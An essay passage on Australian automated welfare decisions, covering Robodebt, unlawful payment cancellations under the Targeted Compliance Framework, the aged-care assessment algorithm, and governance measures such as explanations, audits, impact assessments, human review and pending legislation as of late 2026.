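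But the model would still only estimate income. If it put someone's income at $700 in a fortnight when they had earned $300, the government would be no closer to proving a debt, and the person would find the mistake harder to expose. Averaging was easy to spot because it showed the same income in every fortnight of the year, and Henman could cite a press report about it from December 2016, five months after the online system began. The model's errors would have no such pattern. One person might be billed too much because of their occupation and another because their employer usually gave more overtime, and neither could tell this from the bill.

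A court would also find a learned model harder to assess than the averaging rule. Judges could examine the rule once and see that it conflicted with the Act for everyone it affected. With a model, they might have to ask how accurate it was, for which people, and on what data. The agency could then defend itself by citing the model's high average accuracy, and the argument would shift from whether a particular person owed money to whether the model was good enough. The safer legal question is still what evidence the government has of that person's earnings.

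The developers of a learned model could list every weight and still be unable to give a reason that the claimant could check against the law. Henman proposed in 2017 that agencies publish documentation of how their algorithms work. This would have exposed Robodebt's averaging immediately, but it would reveal much less about a learned model. The problem of explanation could therefore be harder to solve than it was in Robodebt, where Centrelink did not explain a calculation it could have explained. An agency using a learned model might be unable to explain its decisions even if it wanted to.

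A learned model would also spread responsibility more widely. An inquiry into Robodebt could ask who chose averaging, but an inquiry into a learned model would also have to ask who selected the past cases it learned from, who decided what counted as an overpayment in them, and who set the score that triggered a letter. Some of these people might work for a private supplier, and each could truthfully say they had never decided to bill anyone.

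### The penalties that resumed in October 2026

Australia's targeted compliance framework is an automated system that penalises unemployed people who miss obligations such as appointments with an employment service. Its use broke the law in a different way from Robodebt, which never had a lawful basis for its averaged debts. Parliament authorised the framework's penalties, but changes to the law required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cutting off payments, and they did not do so.

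The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* investigated why the employment department had not updated its policies, processes and systems to reflect a legal change it had developed itself, and why it took so long to notice. Officials can start applying a new law as soon as someone tells them about it, but software keeps applying the old one until someone rewrites it, and its output does not show that the law has changed.

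The Ombudsman found that the system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers between April 2022 and July 2024, Shepparton News reported. Many had to produce detailed historical documents to get their money back, much like what people had to do under Robodebt. Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, says about 310,000 people had payments illegally cancelled. The two figures are so far apart that they must reflect different views of which cancellations were unlawful. The Ombudsman's figure is better established, but it does not include everyone who might have a legal claim.

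On 26 October 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations resumed two of the paused penalties. It can again cancel the payments of people who do not reconnect with their employment service within four weeks, and suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, 45 job seekers had their payments cancelled automatically under the first power before the department paused it in September 2024.

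Unlike Centrelink in 2017, the department stopped the cancellations, commissioned reviews of the IT system and the law, and began inviting people to claim compensation. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, its secretary, Duggan, made the October restart conditional on testing and better guidance for decision-makers. He also put his name to the decision, so there is less doubt about who is responsible.

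The protections for individuals look weaker. In September 2026 the department consulted on a draft Digital Protections Framework, which sets out its safeguards for technology in these decisions, and it was still considering the responses when the penalties returned. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, reports that people routinely wait more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties. The centre opposes all compulsory activities for welfare recipients, so it would object even to a well-run system. But the waiting time matters whatever one thinks of the policy, because a person with four weeks to give a valid reason has to be able to reach someone who can accept it.

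Before the pause, the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year, according to the same statement. An appeal can restore one person's payment even if nobody corrects the software that stopped it. In a 2026 lecture, Carney argues that Australian law now handles individual social security grievances well but still does not deal adequately with mass ones.

The remaining penalties, including those for persistent failures to meet obligations, should return in the first quarter of 2027. The government has promised that humans will be involved in key parts of those decisions, with discretion "where required by law". Henman's account of 2017 suggests testing that promise by checking whether an official who thinks the system is wrong can stop the penalty before the person loses any money.

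## The governance measures Henman sets out and how they have fared

The abstract of the 2020 article describes its remedies as innovations "being developed", so Henman was surveying them more than prescribing them. They include technical methods for building and testing software, and institutional measures that guide or bind the agency using it. His own recommendations are clearer in the 2017 paper on Robodebt and in the practical tools he has helped to build since.

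### Technical measures

Explainable-AI methods try to give understandable reasons for a model's output, so they relate to Henman's challenge of accountability and explanation. The simplest methods break a score into parts. Suppose an overpayment model starts every claim at −2.0, then adds 1.2 for a second job, 0.9 for income that changes often and 0.75 for a certain postcode. A claimant with all three has a total *x* of 0.85, which the formula 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*) converts to a score of 0.70. The agency can tell the claimant how much each detail contributed and what would have changed the result. With steady income, the total would be −0.05 and the score 0.49, perhaps too low for an officer to open a case.

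That is more useful than "your score was 0.7". But having an irregular income or living in a particular postcode doesn't break social security law, so the claimant learns why the software flagged them and not whether they owe anything. In complex models the inputs' contributions do not simply add up, so explanation software often varies the inputs slightly, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. This is an approximation, and when two inputs tend to rise together, as the number of jobs and the number of income changes might, different methods can attribute the score to different inputs. These methods probably help developers more than claimants, because developers can use them to spot a model that relies heavily on postcode and investigate why.

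Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a system from the start, by collecting only the data a task needs, restricting who can see it and deleting it afterwards. It partly addresses the challenge of power, because an agency cannot profile people with data it does not hold. It would have done little about Robodebt, which miscalculated debts from a single annual income figure. Using more data, such as the payslips Centrelink already held, would have protected people.

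It can also hinder audits for bias, which compare a tool's errors across groups. Desiere and Struyven could measure the unequal error rates among Flemish jobseekers only because they had data on people's origin. An agency that never records ethnicity lacks the data for such an audit. One solution is for an independent auditor to hold the sensitive data separately.

Audits also need enough cases. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in the majority and 8% of those in a minority. Among 100 honest minority claimants, an auditor would expect eight wrong flags instead of five, but chance alone can easily move such a count by three. Among 2,000, the auditor would expect 160 instead of 100, and chance would typically move the count by only about 12, so the gap would be obvious. Very small groups may never have enough cases for an audit to protect them. Someone also has to establish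 which flags were wrong by investigating cases properly, including some that the tool passed.

### Principles and official guides

The article's references include the OECD's AI principles, the European Commission expert group's ethics guidelines and an ethics framework for Australia, all from 2019. Such principles touch on all four of Henman's challenges but are vague about each. Australia's eight principles, which include contestability and accountability, are voluntary. An agency can endorse contestability and still direct people who dispute a debt to a website that is down. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* described the principles as the closest thing the federal government then had to a framework for automated decisions.

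Carney argues that ethics codes and impact assessments lack force, and the history of official guides supports him. *Use of automated decision-making by government*, a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, lists among its sources a 2004 Administrative Review Council report on automated assistance in administrative decisions. Australian officials had advice on the subject 11 years before the budget that launched Robodebt.

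The case for principles is that regulators need an agreed standard to enforce, and that principles can be broad enough to cover future technology. Australian ministers made a similar argument when they adopted a national framework for assuring AI in government, based on the eight principles. In the Department of Finance's *Statement from Data and Digital Ministers*, they committed to flexibility because the scale and nature of AI developments are uncertain. Flexibility is sensible for a changing technology, but it gives a person whose payment has stopped nothing to rely on.

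Guides have more effect when agencies must go through a reviewer who applies them. New South Wales set up a committee in 2021 that reviews agencies' proposals for purpose-built AI before deployment. The federal Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts the government's bills. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials that a system which itself makes decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority, and that they must consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a bill that would give it. This addresses Henman's concern about legality before the system is built. The guidance would not catch an agency that automates decisions under an existing law and never asks for a new one.

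### Explanations and public documentation

When Henman wrote, scholars disagreed about whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation, and his article cites both sides. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, when it ruled that people can ask for the procedure and principles an automated system actually applied to their data. Australia has no equivalent right. A 2022 review of its Privacy Act proposed a right to request meaningful information about how substantially automated decisions are made. The Australian Government (2026) was still considering this proposal when it responded to a Senate inquiry into AI.

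In 2017 Henman argued that computerisation had led countries to create privacy and data protection rights, and that government by algorithm might call for new citizen rights too. He did not list these rights, but he pointed out that Robodebt had denied people due process and that the government's conduct was exempt even from consumer debt protections. An obvious candidate is therefore a right to at least as much protection against the government as borrowers have against private lenders.

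His other, more specific proposal would require agencies to publish clear documentation, such as flow charts and database specifications, of an algorithm's operation, purpose, assumptions and data. At the least, they would have to give access to the program's code with explanatory comments. Others could read these documents on behalf of welfare recipients, few of whom would read them themselves. During Robodebt, campaigners built one website to help people lodge appeals and another to collect their stories, and community legal centres wrote fact sheets. For machine learning, the documentation would also have to cover the past cases the model learned from, the outcome it predicts, and its error rates for different groups.

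Australia's aged-care system is a recent test of how much publication achieves. Assessors enter an older person's answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithms determine the person's funding level and, for help at home, their priority. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The health department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but when the Ombudsman reported on 26 October it was still unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. Reproduction is a good standard for the documentation Henman wanted, because if an outsider with the published rules and a person's answers cannot arrive at the same funding level, the agency has left something out.

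People still cannot learn what happened in their own case from documentation of the system. Henman is now working with Economic Justice Australia and community legal centres on software that extracts and organises a client's data so that lawyers can contest Centrelink's decisions. The software does not depend on a good explanation from the agency, but the client still has to find a lawyer.

### Finding and assessing systems

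Henman also observed in 2017 that people often do not know an algorithm is involved in a decision, so researchers have to study it through press reports of its effects. He was one of eight researchers who produced a 2024 map of automated decision-making by state and local governments in New South Wales. The state's Ombudsman commissioned the work by tender, and the University of Sydney led it. Such a map lets an ombudsman look for problems before complaints arrive, but it goes out of date as agencies buy and modify software. Its long-term value therefore depends on someone turning it into a register that agencies must keep current.

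The next step is an impact assessment, which reviews a particular system's likely harms before use. Queensland has a general one, the Foundation Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Framework (FAIRA), and Henman published an analysis of it in 2025. If a framework is limited to AI, an agency could reasonably conclude that dividing an annual income by 26 is not AI and skip the assessment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for agencies, as quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, avoids this problem by covering everything from a formula set out in legislation to machine learning.

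Henman's own contribution is narrower and aimed at social services. Trauma-informed practice assumes that many clients have lived through violence, abuse or similar experiences, and that an agency's procedures can harm them further. With a 2023 grant from the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, Henman and colleagues began turning this idea into an audit framework. They published a report on building it in 2024, and the *Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit* and an accompanying design game in 2026. According to the University of Queensland, the project is piloting the online toolkit with human service agencies to help them design and deploy algorithmic services without causing harm.

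An invented case shows what this approach might add to an ordinary risk assessment. A homelessness service plans to text its clients and close the file of anyone who misses two messages. A technical test would check that the texts go out and the files close. Staff thinking about trauma would ask who is likely to miss a message, and might realise that a woman who has fled a violent partner may have thrown away her phone. The service could then have a worker try to find her before closing the file.

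An assessment can help an agency see what it has overlooked, but it is less useful when the agency ignores what it already knows. Under Robodebt, Centrelink at first ignored its own markers for vulnerable clients. Henman cites front-line staff who told the media that every client contacting them about a letter was "extremely anxious, fearful, confused and frustrated", yet the letters continued. An agency under orders to save money can fill in an assessment form as easily as it can ignore an ethics code, so Carney's complaint about force applies to assessments too.

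There is still a good case for these assessments. A design is easiest to change before launch, and participants in the federal government's consultation on automated decisions supported evaluating risks at that stage. An assessment also creates a dated record of what officials knew. If one had listed the objections to income averaging, the Robodebt Royal Commission would have had less work to do, and officials might have hesitated to sign it. No government has enough experts to examine every spreadsheet, so grading systems by risk lets the experts spend their time on the dangerous ones.

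In 2026 Carney went further, arguing that risk-based frameworks misrepresent welfare. For example, a hypothetical claimant receives $600 a fortnight and spends $560 on rent, food and bills. A wrong deduction of $60 would leave them $20 short, and they might miss the rent. An assessor who grades harm in dollars would call this loss minor, so the system would get a light review. Frameworks could meet this objection by measuring losses against the income of the people affected and treating every automatic cut to a subsistence payment as high-risk. That would concede much of Carney's point, since a large part of welfare administration would then need the strictest review and grading systems by risk would save little effort.

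An assessment made before launch also misses later changes. The targeted compliance framework kept cancelling payments after Parliament changed the law. The Ombudsman's recommendations in that case, summarised in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*, include ongoing tests of whether a system's decisions are lawful.

### Why human reviewers defer

Many of these measures promise that a person will check the computer's decision. Automation bias can make this check worthless, even if the reviewer isn't lazy. If a tool is right in 90% of cases, a reviewer working from the same file is right in 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 22% of cases. The tool will be right in 13.5% of all cases and the reviewer in 8.5%, so the tool will be right in about 61% of disagreements. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore always accept the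 tool's answer, which means the review never changes a decision.

Working conditions also encourage reviewers to agree with the system. A reviewer who overrides it has to justify the decision and takes the blame if it goes badly, while one who agrees can blame the computer. If 99 of every 100 results are correct, approving them becomes a habit. A reviewer with three minutes for each case has no time to find the payslip that would prove the system wrong.

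Reviewers add most when they have information the software lacks, for instance from meeting the client. The right decision also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the tool is right in 61% of disputed cancellations, but wrongly stopping a payment does twice the harm of wrongly continuing it, the reviewer should continue the payment. An agency could test its reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their queue, and publish how many they catch.

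In aged care, the government created the opposite problem, because assessors cannot override the tool when they disagree with it. HelloCare (2026) reports that the department had promised them an override in early guidance. Between November 2025, when the tool became mandatory, and June 2026, people made 989 requests for review, roughly nine times the monthly rate in 2024–25, when there were 170 in the full year. The increase does not show how many results were wrong, since people may also have been objecting to a new system. The Ombudsman did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy.

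The department argues in its defence that aged-care money is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently. Unrestricted overrides would bring back differences between assessors. The Ombudsman proposed a more limited legal power for assessment delegates, the officials who make the decisions, to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported that the Senate had passed a human-override bill despite opposition from the governing Labor Party, and that the minister had then promised his own mechanism. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. The Ombudsman's version seems better because delegates could correct a mistake without waiting for a separate review, and a requirement to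 give written reasons would limit inconsistency.

### Australian law in December 2026

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended one in July 2023, with routes to review, plain-language explanations and published rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted both recommendations. The Attorney-General's Department consulted from November 2024 to January 2025, and Henman and Carney were among the seven people who signed a submission from their research centre. The department's *Automated decision-making reform* reports 41 public submissions, whose main themes included clear explanations, human intervention, routes to review and few exemptions. Only 20 people answered the accompanying survey, but none wanted looser rules for machines than for officials.

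In July 2026 the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* again listed a framework for automated decisions as something to develop. Henry Fraser, a law academic at Queensland University of Technology, noted that this renewed a commitment to a three-year-old recommendation. In the meantime, the government has set up other bodies, including an AI Safety Institute that has $29.8 million over four years but will not be a regulator. Pollock (2026) reports in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that a new AI Review Committee will help the public service use AI and manage its risks. Neither body appears to be the independent auditor that the royal commission wanted.

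From 10 December 2026, a new obligation will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions their computer programs make, or substantially help to make, and which kinds of personal information the programs use. It covers decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, it may apply to ordinary software and even where a person makes the final decision. In that case, an agency could not avoid it by adding a nominal human check. The privacy regulator was still consulting on its guidance in May, as OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) shows.

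This satisfies Henman's most basic concern about transparency, that people should be able to find out that an algorithm is in use. It falls well short of the documentation he proposed in 2017. Centrelink could have complied during Robodebt by disclosing that it used tax and income records to identify overpayments, without mentioning averaging.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, has proposed much more. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a single standard for the whole federal government, with transparency about where agencies use automation, human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page with a machine-written summary, adds that agencies would have to assess risks first and give meaningful explanations, and generally could not automate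 discretionary judgements. The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them. Chaney introduced it on 7 September 2026. OPAX lists its second reading, when members debate a bill's principles, under the same date and records nothing later. Without government support, the bill is unlikely to pass.

The government's planned framework would be technology-neutral, so it could cover a simple formula like Robodebt's as well as machine learning. If it includes the explanations, review and human intervention that the consultation favoured, it will address most of Henman's concerns about due process and accountability. Accuracy and bias would depend on how seriously agencies take their risk assessments and whether anyone audits the results. His concern about power is the hardest to legislate for, because an agency could follow all these rules and still profile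 only people who claim benefits. A public register like the one in Chaney's bill would at least show Parliament which groups the government profiles.
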